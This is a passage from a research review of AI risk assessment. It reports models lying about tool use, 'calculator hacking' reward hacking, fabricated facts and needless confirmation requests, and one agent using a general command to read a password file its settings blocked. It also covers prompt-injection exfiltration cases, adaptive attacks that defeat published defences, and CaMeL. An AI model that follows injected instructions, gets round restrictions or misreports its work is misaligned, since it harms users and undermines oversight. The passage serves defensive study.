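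ARC and the levels respond to different changes. If the vendor gives the email assistant a payment tool but still requires approval for every consequential step, it stays at level 4, but ARC adds risks such as unauthorised transactions and leaked payment credentials. If a company lets the assistant write to customers without being asked, it rises to level 5, and ARC adds "official communication", which brings the risk of promises the company cannot keep.

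The impact and likelihood scores are judgements, and Khoo and colleagues do not report whether two assessors would reach the same scores. They acknowledge that ARC has not been evaluated empirically, and they leave validation of the risks and controls to later work. Until then, a governance team can use ARC's likelihood scores to help set priorities, but not as estimates of how often something will happen.

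### Does risk rise with autonomy?

All these methods assume that more autonomy, or more kinds of action, means more risk. Mitchell, Ghosh and colleagues (2025) defend the claim about autonomy at length in *Fully Autonomous AI Agents Should Not be Developed*, using an argument with five premises.

1. Agents form a scale, from a program that only displays a model's text, through programs that choose tools and plan several steps, to one that writes and runs new code. At each step up, people control less of what happens and the system controls more.
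2. The underlying models make mistakes and behave inconsistently at every point on the scale.
3. The more a system controls, the more ways its mistakes have of doing harm. A wrong answer on a screen becomes a wrong choice of tool, and then a chain of errors. Steps that look safe individually can also combine into something harmful.
4. At the top of the scale, a system can write code that its developers did not foresee, and it might use that code to override their limits. Lower down, developers control the code and can, for example, block messages to third parties.
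5. Some benefits grow with autonomy, including convenience and efficiency, but full autonomy has no clear benefit of its own.

They conclude that developers should build agents that leave people some control, and should not build fully autonomous ones.

The argument depends heavily on its third premise. To support it, Mitchell and colleagues collected published claims about agents, sorted them under 14 values such as privacy, safety and truthfulness, and judged how the risk to each value changes with autonomy. They report no measure of agreement between raters and do not compare rates of harm at different levels of autonomy. Their historical example is a false alarm in 1980, when computers indicated that more than 2,000 Soviet missiles were heading for North America. People discovered the error by checking other warning systems. The example shows that a human check can prevent a disaster,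 but not how often such checks work.

The fourth premise depends on where full autonomy begins. Mitchell and colleagues define full autonomy as writing and running code "beyond predefined constraints". Eight of the ten AutoGen applications could already run any code, but a container is a predefined constraint. Whether an agent counts as fully autonomous may therefore depend on whether it can escape its container.

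Feng and colleagues give a reason to doubt the fifth premise. They note that when material is too complex for the user to follow, involving the user may introduce errors that the agent would have avoided. They also accept that carefully developing a level 5 agent may be justified inside a closed simulation, although they expect the risks to outweigh the benefits in most cases.

A different reply is that systems with little autonomy can do harm too. A chatbot with no tools, for example, can still encourage dependence or self-harm. Mitchell and colleagues themselves supply much of the evidence for this reply. For seven of their 14 values, including accuracy, trust and humanlikeness, they list risks that come with the model and are present at every level of autonomy.

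This reply limits how assessors can use autonomy as a score, but it does not refute the argument, because risk could still rise with autonomy from a starting point that is already high. Removing the approval step probably makes the email assistant riskier. But it doesn't follow that an assistant that sends plumbers' appointments without approval is riskier than a chatbot that takes no actions but talks to distressed teenagers.

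### Training compute as a legal proxy

European law uses a much simpler number. The EU's AI Act sets special rules for general-purpose models that pose "systemic risk". Under Article 51, as ai-act-law.eu reproduces it, the law presumes that a model has "high impact capabilities" if its training took more than 10²⁵ floating-point operations, which are single steps of arithmetic. A common rule of thumb is that training a text model takes six operations for every parameter (an adjustable number inside the model) and every token (a piece of a word in the training text). A model with 100 billion parameters trained on 17 trillion tokens would therefore just pass the threshold:

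6 × 10¹¹ × 1.7 × 10¹³ ≈ 1.02 × 10²⁵.

Anyone with the developer's training records can calculate this figure without running the finished model, and two people who do so should get nearly the same result. Outsiders may have to estimate it.

A model can also come under these rules without passing the compute threshold. According to the European Commission's *General FAQ*, the Commission may designate a model whose capabilities or impact match those of the most advanced models, either on its own initiative or after an alert from a scientific panel. A separate set of answers from the Commission lists criteria that include evaluations of the model's capabilities, its number of users, its scalability and its access to tools. Technology's Legal Edge's *European Commission publishes guidelines on obligations for general purpose AI models* (2025) reports that providers above the threshold may contest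 the presumption with evidence about what their model can do.

The most common objection is that the threshold is out of date. It dates from 2023, and as developers find more efficient methods, later models can reach the same capability with less computation, so a fixed threshold can miss highly capable ones. As computing gets cheaper, the threshold also covers models that are no longer near the frontier. The Act already requires the Commission to amend the threshold when technical progress makes that necessary.

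In *EU countries will soon be informed on updating ‘systemic’ AI model threshold*, Bertuzzi (2025) reported that France and Germany had pushed for a higher threshold to ease the burden on local firms, and that experts including the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio had supported a revision. By April 2026 the Commission had still not committed to a revision, though tens of models looked set to pass the threshold within months, Bertuzzi (2026) reported in *AI model providers' outdated regulatory threshold a looming test*.

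Carey, a legal scholar at Stockholm University, makes a more basic criticism, which updating the number would not address. Carey argues that "systemic risk" in the Act is less a concrete threshold than a stand-in for uncertainty about these models, and that the Act leaves private actors to make key decisions about what the term covers.

Since 2 August 2026, the Commission has been able to enforce the rules by evaluating models, restricting their access to the market and fining providers up to 3% of global turnover or €15 million (Stan, 2026, *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access*). Lawmakers amended the Act in 2026, partly because technical standards were late. The European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025), a research note updated in October 2026, records that the Commission had not yet requested any standards for general-purpose models. Companies can follow a code of practice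 instead, but this does not give them the legal presumption of compliance that a formal standard would.

The same note describes the Act as regulating systems according to their risks and general-purpose models according to their capabilities. That description fits the compute threshold, which reflects what models could do in 2023 rather than any record of harm they did. The threshold also applies to the model rather than the product. The same amount of compute went into training the email assistant's model whether or not the vendor gives the assistant a send tool, and however many owners it has.

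### Matching a product to past incidents

*RiskLens* (Tang, Zhang and Huang, 2026) describes a tool that assesses a planned product by looking for relevant past incidents of harm. They built it from 10,443 products listed on the website Product Hunt and 2,034 incidents from AIAAIC, a public catalogue of harms and controversies involving AI.

Several earlier tools help designers anticipate harm. AHA! uses a language model to write examples of how a system's failures could affect different groups of people. ExploreGen generates possible uses of a technology and sorts them by the risk categories of the EU's AI Act. BLIP gathers undesirable consequences of technology from online articles, and Farsight finds incident reports whose wording resembles the prompt a developer is writing. RiskLens adds an explicit comparison of features, so that a user can see why the tool chose an incident.

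The original version compares a product with an incident on eight features. Two are technical (type of technology and class of model), three are operational (field of use, setting and scale) and three are user-facing (who uses it, how they interact with it and what it produces). GPT-4o, an OpenAI model, reads the descriptions and picks one value for each feature. RiskLens then calculates

score = σ(β₁m₁ + … + β₈m₈ + βₜs + b), where σ(x) = 1/(1 + e^(−x)).

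Each m is 1 if the product and the incident share that feature and 0 if not, s measures the similarity of the two texts, and the β weights and b come from training. Type of technology has the largest weight, 1.178, followed by field of use at 1.058. An incident that scores 0.20 when it shares neither of these features with the product would score about 0.70 if it shared both.

The score predicts how GPT-4o would rate an incident's relevance to a product, not the probability of harm. Tang and colleagues trained the weights on 40,000 pairs of products and incidents that GPT-4o had rated for relevance. When they then had GPT-4o compare RiskLens's suggestions with those of a simpler method that used only textual similarity, it chose RiskLens's in 212 of 246 comparisons (86.2%). For Selzy, an email marketing tool, RiskLens suggested a case in which researchers used ChatGPT to write phishing emails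 that could get past spam filters. The simpler method suggested an incident in which Amazon's Alexa proposed a dangerous physical challenge.

In a further test on 150 products from November 2024 to June 2026, after the training period, RiskLens won 85.3% of comparisons judged by GPT-4o. Tang and colleagues also asked 21 people familiar with AI to use the tool, and added 13 features based on their comments, including existing safeguards, vulnerable groups and the applicable law. The expanded version won 91.4% of comparisons, up from 86.2%. However, the researchers had also revised the judging criteria in line with the same comments, so the rise does not by itself show that the suggestions improved.

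GPT-4o thus extracted the features, supplied the training ratings and judged the results. To check its judgements, one researcher rated 50 comparisons and a second verified the ratings. These ratings agreed with GPT-4o's in 86% of cases (kappa = 0.71), which is substantial, but the sample was small and the raters had helped make the tool. After using RiskLens, the 21 participants rated their risk assessments more highly on all 11 measures, including completeness and confidence. The study had no control group, and no independent evaluator graded the assessments.

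The choice of features matters particularly for agents. The share of products that GPT-4o classed as autonomous agents rose from 1.0% in the first collection to 18.0% in the later one. None of the original eight features covers whether a person approves each action or which private data the system can read, so two email assistants that differ only in their approval step could have the same values for all eight. The expanded version includes existing safeguards, but that feature ranks only fourteenth of 21 by weight. Tang and colleagues also accept that recording a safeguard does not show whether it would interrupt a particular failure.

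The test on later products also did not check whether those products later caused the harms that RiskLens had suggested. To check this, researchers could take the products listed in 2023 and 2024, record the incidents RiskLens matches to each, and count how many products had a similar incident by 2026 and how many had none. They could not rely on AIAAIC for the count, because a small product can harm its users without anyone reporting it to a public catalogue.

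## Prompt injection: secure design against tested resistance

Since 2025, security researchers have used the presence of the lethal trifecta by itself to predict harm, while others have measured how well models resist the attacks it makes possible. Prompt injection therefore allows an unusually direct comparison between design-based and behaviour-based assessment.

### A forecast from three permissions

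The forecast comes from Simon Willison, a software developer who helped to coin the term "prompt injection". In *The lethal trifecta for AI agents*, Willison (2025) warned that an attacker can easily trick an agent into handing over private data if the agent has access to that data, reads text the attacker could have written, and can communicate with the outside world. The model receives its owner's request and the contents of a web page as one sequence of text, and it cannot reliably distinguish the owner's instructions from anyone else's. If the agent reads its owner's email, anyone who knows the address can send it instructions without breaking into any system.

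An assessor can apply this test to the email assistant's list of tools without knowing which model it runs on. But the warning is that theft is easy as well as possible, and how easy it is depends on how often the assistant's model follows a stranger's instructions. Willison was deeply suspicious of filters that vendors advertise as catching 95% of attacks, because an attacker can keep trying until one gets through.

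Meta's *Agents Rule of Two* (2025) turned the warning into a rule for developers: an agent should have no more than two of the following properties in any one session.

| Property | How an email assistant could do without it |
|---|---|
| A. It processes untrustworthy inputs | It reads mail only from trusted senders, such as close friends |
| B. It can reach sensitive systems or private data | It runs in a test environment with no real mail |
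| C. It can change things or communicate externally | It writes only to trusted recipients, or a person checks each draft |

Property C is broader than Willison's third condition, because it also covers an agent that deletes files or spends money without leaking anything. The assistant needs all three properties to find a plumber, since it searches old emails, reads the plumber's website and sends a message. Meta advises that such an agent should not work unsupervised, so the owner would have to approve the message. An agent may also change configuration partway through a session, for example by browsing the web, then losing its outside connection before it opens private data.

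Approval may be the weakest part of the rule. Meta concedes that a user may blindly confirm a warning, and an experiment Anthropic published in August 2026 suggests that most users do. As Willison describes it, 1,053 paid testers used a coding agent, and partway through each session the experimenters replaced one request for permission with a clearly dangerous command. Only 13.6% of the testers refused it. Anthropic calculated that its automatic check would have blocked 89% of these commands. Anthropic sells that check, and paid testers may be less careful than people working on their own files. Even so, an assessor should not assume that an approval step will stop most attacks.

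### What happened to products with all three permissions

Willison listed 14 products in which the flaw had appeared between April 2023 and February 2025, including ChatGPT, Slack and Amazon Q, and three more from the few weeks before he wrote. One of those three was Microsoft 365 Copilot. The security firm Aim Labs disclosed the Copilot flaw on 11 June 2025 under the name EchoLeak. A single email could make Copilot send out internal data without the recipient clicking on anything. Microsoft fixed the flaw and said no customers had been affected.

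Willison knew about these cases when he wrote the warning, so none of them counts as a successful prediction. Cases that came to light afterwards are a fairer test. The table lists six that he recorded over the next 13 months, with the date of each note.

| Date | Product | How data could get out |
|---|---|---|
| 19 September 2025 | Notion 3.0 | The web search tool accepted full web addresses, which can carry text |
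| 26 September 2025 | Salesforce AgentForce | The list of approved image sites included an expired domain, which researchers then registered |
| 25 November 2025 | Google Antigravity | The browser's list of approved sites included one that lets anybody log incoming requests |
| 14 January 2026 | Claude Cowork | The list of approved sites included Anthropic's own file service, where an attacker could hold an account |
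| 26 May 2026 | Microsoft Copilot Cowork | The agent could email its user without approval, and opening the email loaded images from outside |
| 15 July 2026 | Claude chat | The tool for opening web pages could follow links on pages it had already opened |

The forecast did well in these cases. Notion's flaw was found the day after the product's release, and an assessor could have predicted it from the feature list. In at least four of the six cases, the vendor had tried to restrict where data could go, but the restriction had a gap. Someone reading the specification might have concluded that data could not get out. As an earlier section showed, the chance of such a mistake limits how much assurance any design guarantee can give. Antigravity's default settings also stopped its model from opening certain files, including one that held passwords for other services, but the model found a general-purpose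 command that could read that file.

However, these cases show only that theft is possible. Willison's list, like other lists of known failures, could not include false alarms, and the forecast included no time frame for a given product to fail.

Demonstrating a flaw is also different from stealing data. Researchers found the flaws in the table, and the notes describe no theft from a customer. In September 2025 Willison told *The Economist* that nobody had yet lost millions of dollars this way. He also predicted that coding agents would suffer a security failure comparable to the Challenger disaster during 2026, and in August he still hoped to be wrong. Incident catalogues, examined in a later section, better show how much actual harm injection causes.

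### Fixed attacks and adaptive attacks

Behaviour-based assessment measures how often an agent follows an attacker's instructions. The most popular test is AgentDojo (Debenedetti et al., 2024). Each case gives an agent an ordinary task and some simulated tools, then hides an attacker's instruction in one tool's output. For the email assistant, the task might be to summarise the week's mail, and the hidden instruction might be to forward a security code to a stranger. The **attack success rate** is the share of cases in which the agent does what the attacker wanted. AgentDojo also records how often the agent completes its user's task, because an agent that did nothing would otherwise get a perfect score.

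The attacks in AgentDojo are fixed in advance. *Scaling Adaptive Prompt Injection Attacks with Agent Swarms* (Kurakin, Karande and colleagues, 2026) reports that such attacks no longer worked on the newest models by mid-2025. Developers of add-on defences also reported attack success rates close to zero.

Nasr, Carlini and colleagues (2025), in *The Attacker Moves Second*, tested whether those figures would hold against an adaptive attacker, who studies the defence and adjusts to it. Of the 12 published defences they tested, ten mainly concern prompt injection and two mainly jailbreaks, in which the attacker is the user. Most of the original papers had reported attack success rates near zero, but under adaptive attack most of the rates exceeded 90%.

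| How the defence works | Example | Adaptive attack success |
|---|---|---|
| Wording that directs the model to trusted text | Spotlighting, prompt sandwiching | Above 95% |
| Training on known attacks | MetaSecAlign | 96% |
| A separate program that screens text | Protect AI, PromptGuard, Model Armor | Above 90% |
| A separate program that screens text | PIGuard | 71% |
| A hidden second run that should expose an attack | MELON | 76%, or 95% if the attacker knows how it works |

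On AgentDojo's fixed attacks, the success rate against spotlighting and prompt sandwiching was as low as 1%, and MetaSecAlign's developers reported 2%. On a selected set of scenarios, an automated search for attacks succeeded in 69%, while human participants in a contest with more than 500 entrants collectively succeeded in all of them.

These rates do not estimate how often customers would suffer an attack. The attackers had ample computing power and sometimes received useful feedback, such as a filter's confidence score. Nasr and colleagues also tested different defences on different benchmarks, so readers cannot use the table to rank them. But the original results were meant to show that the defences worked, and for most of the defences that conclusion was wrong. A low success rate for earlier attacks was almost useless for predicting what a determined attacker could do.

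### Whether better models resist better

Two public competitions tested agents against large numbers of human attackers. *Security Challenges in AI Agent Deployment* (2025) reports on the first, which ran from 8 March to 6 April 2025. Almost 2,000 people made about 1.8 million attempts to make 22 models break the rules of 44 simulated workplaces. They succeeded more than 62,000 times, including at least once for every type of forbidden behaviour. Attacks hidden in outside material succeeded in 27.1% of sessions, compared with 5.7% for attacks typed directly to the agent.

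Larger and more capable models were not reliably safer. GPT-4.5 was about ten times the size of GPT-4o and did better on capability tests, but was not correspondingly harder to attack. Two other OpenAI models, o3-mini and o4-mini, had similar capabilities, but attacks succeeded against them at very different rates. Giving models more time to reason did not consistently help either.

*How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* (Dziemian, Lin and colleagues, 2026) describes a follow-up on instructions hidden in outside material. This time the attacker usually had to make the agent do something harmful and also keep any sign of it out of the agent's final answer. The 464 participants made about 272,000 attempts on 13 models. Success rates ranged from 0.5% for Claude Opus 4.5 to 8.5% for Gemini 2.5 Pro.

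In the follow-up, attack success rates had a correlation of −0.31 with scores on a test of scientific knowledge. More capable models were slightly harder to attack, but the link was not statistically significant. With only 13 models, the true correlation could plausibly lie anywhere from about −0.74, a fairly strong link, to +0.29. Within the Claude family, the most capable model was also the most resistant. Dziemian and colleagues think that, across companies, a model's family and training matter more than its raw capability. Gemini 2.5 Pro and Kimi K2 had similar scores on the knowledge test, but attackers succeeded 8.5% of the time against Gemini and 4.8% against Kimi.

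The low percentages are rates per attempt, so they don't show how many scenarios were eventually broken. Opus 4.5 resisted 99.5% of about 12,000 attempts, but participants still found a successful attack in 13 of its 37 scenarios. The rate per attempt is more relevant to an owner whose assistant faces one careless attacker, while the share of scenarios broken is a better guide to the risk from a patient one. Both figures may overstate the danger in ordinary use, because participants could see the agent's conversation and knew which action they had to cause.

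The competition also showed that an attack that succeeds against one model can threaten products built on others. The attacks that had succeeded against Opus 4.5 worked against each of the other models between 44% and 81% of the time. Dziemian and colleagues concluded that training models to resist attacks is not enough and that developers should also change how they build agents.

### Keeping strangers' text away from the plan

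The 12 defences that Nasr and colleagues tested are all meant to stop the model from being fooled or to detect when it has been. Another approach is to assume that a model will sometimes be fooled and limit the consequences. Beurer-Kellner and co-authors (2025) proposed six design patterns for this, which generally restrict what the agent can do and prevent untrusted text from determining which actions it takes. Khoo and colleagues describe these patterns as offering "provable resistance" to prompt injection.

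CaMeL, a system that Debenedetti and colleagues introduced in 2025, applies this idea by separating control (the choice of actions) from data (the details those actions use). *CaMeLoT* (2026) explains its parts. If the email assistant used CaMeL, it would handle the search for a plumber as follows:

1. One model reads the owner's request and writes a plan as a short program. The plan is to find a plumber in the old emails, look up opening hours on the website and send a message.
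2. A second model reads the emails and the website. It cannot use tools or change the plan, and it only supplies details such as an address or a time.
3. An ordinary program, the interpreter, carries out the plan. It attaches a tag to every detail, which it uses to control where that detail may go. (CaMeL's designers call these tags "capabilities", in a different sense from a model's capability.)
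4. Before each use of a tool, the interpreter checks the tags against the company's policies. One policy might forbid sending private text to an address taken from a web page.

If the plumber's website contains hidden text telling the assistant to forward the owner's bank letters, the second model may be misled by it but cannot add a forwarding step. At worst, it can supply a false detail, such as the attacker's address instead of the plumber's. Separating the two models would not by itself stop the assistant from writing to that address, so CaMeL also needs the tags and policies.

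This protection does not depend on how persuasive the hidden text is, so an adaptive attacker gains nothing by rewording it. But it covers only actions, so a hostile website can still make the assistant report the wrong opening hours. The protection also fails if the company writes a bad policy, or if the owner pastes an attacker's text into the request. *Operationalizing CaMeL* (2025) identifies a more technical weakness. CaMeL writes its plans in a restricted form of the programming language Python, and some features of Python make it hard to prove in advance where data will flow.

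CaMeL also makes the agent less useful. If the owner asks the assistant to "do whatever my accountant's email says", it cannot write the whole plan before reading the email. Debenedetti and colleagues reported that CaMeL completed 77% of AgentDojo's tasks, compared with 84% for an unprotected agent. *Can CaMeLs Talk?* (2026) describes the loss as comparatively modest and likely to shrink as models get better at planning and writing code. On AgentDojo, CaMeL was substantially more secure than spotlighting and prompt sandwiching.

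A secure design such as CaMeL can cost more to run. *CaMeLs Can Use Computers Too* (2026) compares agents on 17 computer-use tasks. CaMeL increased the models' output from about 13,000 tokens to 456,000, and the outside models cost $5.40. An extra check against misleading screen content raised that cost to $11.57.

### What newer models can withstand

Results from 2026 show large improvements but vary greatly with the setting. In February, Anthropic published figures for Claude Opus 4.6, which VentureBeat reported. All 200 attempts in a restricted coding environment failed. When the model operated a graphical interface without safeguards, a single attempt succeeded 17.8% of the time, and at least one of 200 attempts succeeded 78.6% of the time. Safeguards reduced the 200-attempt figure to 57.1%.

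If each attempt had an independent 17.8% chance of success, attackers would have reached 78.6% after about eight attempts. They needed 200, which suggests that some situations are easy to exploit and others very hard. An assessor therefore cannot calculate the risk from a persistent attacker from the single-attempt rate alone.

Later Claude models resisted prompt injection better in browsers. VentureBeat reports that 31.5% of attack attempts against Opus 4.8 succeeded across 129 browser environments, before safeguards. According to The Decoder's *Opus 5 may have solved browser-based prompt injection*, no attacks succeeded against Opus 5 across 129 scenarios. This comparison may overstate the improvement, because Opus 5 was tested in Anthropic's own software, which may include safeguards that the Opus 4.8 figure leaves out. In a separate test by the security firm Gray Swan, the attack success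 rate after 15 attempts fell from 5.5% for Opus 4.8 to 2.0% for Opus 5.

Anthropic also commissioned an outside firm, Trajectory Labs, to test its coding agent. Willison reports that none of 720 attempts succeeded against three recent Claude models. If the attempts were independent, the rule of three would put the upper bound on the success rate at about 0.4%. But they covered only 72 scenarios, and if attempts within a scenario tend to succeed or fail together, the bound could be as high as 4%. Neither figure applies to attacks unlike those in the test. For example, Willison doubts that the automatic check could catch instructions telling the agent to install a malicious software package.

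New model versions do not always resist prompt injection better than older ones. VentureBeat notes that Opus 4.8 resisted attacks on coding agents less well than its predecessor. Anthropic reported that another model, Mythos 5, had the best result so far on Gray Swan's benchmark but scored between two earlier models on coding and computer-use safety tests. Simula's *CAISS analysis of Anthropics system card for Fable 5 and Mythos 5* summarises work by researchers who read the same system card as showing that the model and its safeguards had become less effective at blocking prompt injection.

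Attackers are improving too. In November 2026, Kurakin and colleagues at Google DeepMind tested seven models in 100 invented scenarios. A group of AI agents searched together for text that would make each model take an action unrelated to its user's request. The table gives the percentage of scenarios in which four of the models resisted the attack. The weaker attacker ran on Gemini 3.6 Flash, and the stronger one on Gemini 4 Argon.

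| Model under attack | Weaker attacker, 150 attempts | Stronger attacker, 150 attempts | Stronger attacker, up to 320 attempts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 4 Argon | 100% | 87% | 66% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 76% | 34% | 10% |
| Kimi K3 | 9% | 5% | 1% |
| GLM-5.3 | 8% | 1% | 1% |

Gemini 4 Argon would have received a perfect score if tested with only the weaker attacker, but the stronger attacker eventually succeeded against the same model in about a third of the scenarios. Kimi K3 and GLM-5.3 resisted almost no attacks, despite performing well on ordinary capability tests.

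The experiment may exaggerate the danger of theft because the unwanted actions were mostly harmless, such as recording a blood pressure reading. A model that takes such an action might still refuse to send out bank letters. Kurakin and colleagues chose harmless actions to measure whether a model follows a stranger's instructions separately from whether it detects a crime. They also switched off the additional defences that Google puts around its models.

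*INFUSE* (2026), a benchmark from October, tested a wider range of models and found less encouraging results. On average, 19.6% of attacks succeeded according to a language model judge and 15.4% according to a simpler automatic check. No model explicitly refused more than 1% of the time.

### Whether the design rule is still needed

Meta presented the Rule of Two as a temporary measure until models can reliably detect and refuse prompt injection, so better test results could justify dropping it. Willison's claim that theft is possible holds at any attack success rate above zero. His claim that it is easy has become much weaker for the best models, though it still describes many others well. An assessor can therefore no longer judge from the permissions alone how easy theft would be.

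Vendors have responded differently. In August 2026 Anthropic made its automatic check the default for most users of its coding agent, and one of its employees suggested describing the results as "defeating the lethal trifecta". In June OpenAI had released an optional Lockdown Mode for ChatGPT, which limits the outside connections an attacker could use to collect stolen data but does not try to stop the model from reading hostile text. OpenAI's head of security recommended it for people at elevated risk, who would accept some loss of function. Willison inferred that ChatGPT's ordinary settings do not robustly protect against a determined attacker.

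The design failures of 2025 and 2026 came from specific gaps, such as an expired domain. Once a vendor closes a gap, it stays closed however an attacker words the request. Nobody can repair a model's susceptibility to prompt injection as precisely, but a resistant model offers some protection when the vendor has overlooked a gap.

For this reason Kurakin and colleagues recommend using several layers of defence. Suppose 2% of attacks get past the email assistant's model, and the assistant's limit on recipients can be bypassed in 1% of installations. If the two failures are independent, an attack on a randomly chosen customer succeeds 0.02% of the time. But an attacker who knows which customers have the faulty limit will target only them, and succeed 2% of the time.

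## Predicting how often a model will misbehave after release

Prompt injection tests measure what an attacker can achieve. A company about to release a chatbot also needs to know how often the chatbot will mislead ordinary users or help with something it should refuse. In 2026 OpenAI published forecasts of these rates and compared them with how its models behaved after release.

### Why ordinary tests predict poorly

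Bengio and colleagues describe an **evaluation gap** between a model's results in tests before release and its behaviour in the real world, and give three reasons for it. First, many benchmarks do not measure what they are meant to, since a model can often find the right answer to a multiple-choice question by a shortcut. Second, a model with good scores may still behave badly in use. In one study they cite, models trained to sound warmer became 10 to 30 percentage points more likely to make errors such as endorsing conspiracy theories or giving unsafe medical advice, although their benchmark scores hardly changed. Third, testers cannot think of every failure in advance. For example, putting a harmful request into the past tense has been enough to get past safety training.

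Measured safety also depends on the format of the test. *Safety Under Scaffolding* (2026) reports that it can differ by about 5 to 20 percentage points between formats, and that testers cannot predict the size of the difference from results in one format alone.

One remedy is to test a new model on conversations that people have already had with an old one.

### Replaying old conversations with a new model

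Williams, Sheahan and colleagues (2026), in *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, call this method **deployment simulation**. It has five steps:

1. Take a random sample of recent conversations with the current model. Cut each one off after a message from the user.
2. Have the new model write the next reply.
3. Run an automated audit of the replies, looking for kinds of misbehaviour that nobody has seen before.
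4. Add any new kinds to the list of known ones, fix the grading instructions for each, and count. The share of replies at fault is the forecast.
5. After release, grade real conversations with the same instructions and compare the two rates.

The vendor of the email assistant could do this with last month's requests. It would not need to invent test cases, and the mix of requests would resemble what the new model will receive.

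Williams and colleagues used about 1.3 million ChatGPT conversations from August 2025 to March 2026, covering four models, the "Thinking" versions of GPT-5 to GPT-5.4, which reason before they answer. They tracked 20 categories of behaviour. Eleven concern content that OpenAI forbids or treats as sensitive, such as harassment, help with violent crime and encouraging emotional dependence. Eight concern misleading or evasive conduct, such as inventing a tool's output or claiming to have finished a task. The last is whether the model's reasoning mentions being tested. Another model, GPT-5 Thinking, graded the conversations, so even the rates reported as "actual" are based on a model's judgements.

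The sample included only users who let OpenAI use their data to improve its models. It excluded temporary chats, conversations with attached files, OpenAI's own staff and ChatGPT Enterprise customers. It also excluded Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, and everything that came through the API, which developers use to build their own products, such as an email assistant built on GPT-5.4.

### Whether each behaviour would rise or fall

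OpenAI's existing tests include Challenging Prompts, a set of real prompts on which earlier models had misbehaved. It covers nine of the forbidden-content categories, and Williams and colleagues compared it with deployment simulation on those nine across three releases. In 13 cases, the actual rate of misbehaviour changed by a factor of at least 1.5. Deployment simulation correctly predicted the direction of the change in 12 of them (92%), and Challenging Prompts did so in 7 (54%). Across all the tracked categories, simulation correctly predicted the direction of 84% of changes this large.

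Half of the prediction errors from Challenging Prompts were on extremism. Every model answered all the extremism prompts safely, so the test could not detect any change, even though the rate of unsafe answers after release rose, fell and rose again.

Only four of the 13 cases behind the 92% figure came from GPT-5.4, the one release for which the researchers fixed their forecasts before seeing the results. They reconstructed the other nine afterwards. The 13 cases also exclude smaller changes, and an assessor cannot know before release which rates will change by a factor of 1.5. Williams and colleagues report in an appendix that, with small changes included, simulation scored 20 out of 27 and Challenging Prompts scored 16.

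### The comparison with no change at all

Simulation also forecasts the rates themselves, with a median error of a factor of 1.5, according to OpenAI's summary of the work, *Predicting model behavior before release by simulating deployment* (2026). Forecast and actual rates had a correlation of 0.91 on a logarithmic scale. A forecaster who copied the old model's rates would get much of that correlation too, because some behaviours are hundreds of times more common than others in every model.

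The table compares such a copied forecast with the simulated one for seven of the 20 categories. All figures are per 100,000 replies.

| Behaviour | Actual rate, GPT-5.2 | Forecast for GPT-5.4 | Actual rate, GPT-5.4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lying about tools | 65.0 | 198.2 | 206.8 |
| Needless requests for confirmation | 45.0 | 22.6 | 17.6 |
| Help with violent wrongdoing | 25.0 | 15.9 | 15.9 |
| Hateful content | 17.9 | 25.1 | 39.0 |
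| Encouraging emotional dependence | 12.6 | 10.6 | 32.1 |
| Fabricated facts | 267.7 | 127.2 | 322.3 |
| Calculator hacking | 11.0 | 1.7 | 35.2 |

Some of these forecasts were excellent. For example, it would have been valuable to know before release that lies about tools would triple. Other forecasts were worse than none because they got the direction of the change wrong.

Williams and colleagues had registered a formal test in advance: simulation should forecast GPT-5.4's rates better than the assumption that nothing would change. If K of N replies are at fault and the forecast rate is p, the score for a category is

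−[K ln p + (N − K) ln(1 − p)] / N,

and a lower score is better. Simulation had the better score in 11 of the 20 categories, but its average was slightly worse, so the test gave no support to the claim (p = 0.66, where researchers usually look for a value below 0.05). This score gives most weight to common behaviours. Simulation lost more on fabricated facts and calculator hacking than it gained on lying about tools.

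Simulation did best in categories where the rate of misbehaviour changed a lot. Its forecasts were off by a smaller factor than the assumption of no change in 8 of the 11 categories where the rate changed by a factor of at least 1.5, but in only 3 of the 9 where it changed less. Simulation adds errors of its own, and these matter most when the old rate is already close to the new one.

A company deciding whether to release a model sees the forecast before it knows the actual rates. In the published figures, simulation predicted that the rates of eight categories of misbehaviour would rise or fall from GPT-5.2's actual rates by a factor of at least 1.5. Five moved in the predicted direction. The other three, including fabricated facts and calculator hacking, were predicted to fall but rose.

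Williams and colleagues registered a first set of forecasts on 6 March 2026, before GPT-5.4 came out. After the release they made the simulation more realistic, and on 20 April they registered new forecasts. Nobody on the team looked at the results until the following day, so both sets were blind, although only the first came before the release.

The researchers then found two mistakes. One had made Challenging Prompts look less accurate than it was. The other was a copying error that recorded GPT-5.2's rate of fabricated facts as 74 instead of 267.7, which favoured simulation. The p-value against the assumption of no change was 0.64 in the first version, 0.20 in the second and 0.66 after the corrections. The final p-value against Challenging Prompts was 0.047, but Williams and colleagues say this should not count as confirmation because they corrected the figures after seeing the outcomes.

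### Calculator hacking

The worst forecast concerned a behaviour that first appeared in GPT-5.1. In **calculator hacking**, the model uses its web browsing tool as a calculator and behaves as though it had searched the web. OpenAI classes this as reward hacking, in which a model learns to earn reward during training without doing what its trainers wanted. The answer may well be right, but the model misleads the user about where it came from.

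Williams and colleagues ran their audit on a simulated deployment of GPT-5.1 and found that it would have revealed calculator hacking before release. This was the only significant new kind of misbehaviour they knew of in ChatGPT over the period. They describe the result as limited evidence for deployment simulation, because it rests on one fairly common behaviour that they already knew about.

Forecasting its rate in GPT-5.4 went badly. Simulation implied a fall from 11.0 to 1.7 per 100,000, and the rate rose to 35.2, about 21 times the forecast. To find out why, Williams and colleagues ran a second simulation after release, in which GPT-5.4 replied to a sample of its own conversations. This splits the error into two factors:

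actual rate / forecast = (actual rate / rate on GPT-5.4's own conversations) × (rate on GPT-5.4's own conversations / forecast).

The first factor compares real use with a simulation of the same model on the same kind of conversations, so any difference must come from the environment, meaning the software and tools around the model. The second factor compares two simulations that differ only in the source of the conversations they replay, so it measures how much users' requests had changed since GPT-5.2.

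If the environment had been perfect, the largest error in any category would have been a factor of about 2.5. The environment must therefore account for a factor of at least 8 in the error for calculator hacking.

Williams and colleagues think the main cause of the discrepancy was that they generated the simulated replies with different software from the software that serves ChatGPT's users. They have since fixed this. Imperfect copies of the tools could also have contributed, because calculator hacking requires a browser tool, and the model might behave differently if the simulated browser responds differently from the real one. Reproducing tools remains the harder problem, because a tool's response depends on things outside the conversation, such as what was on a website that day.

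The choice of conversations also affects the forecast, though less. Misbehaviour rates often changed more while a model was in use than when the next model replaced it. Updates to ChatGPT's standing instructions may partly explain the changes during use. Williams and colleagues sampled conversations from a long period and now think the most recent ones would have worked better.

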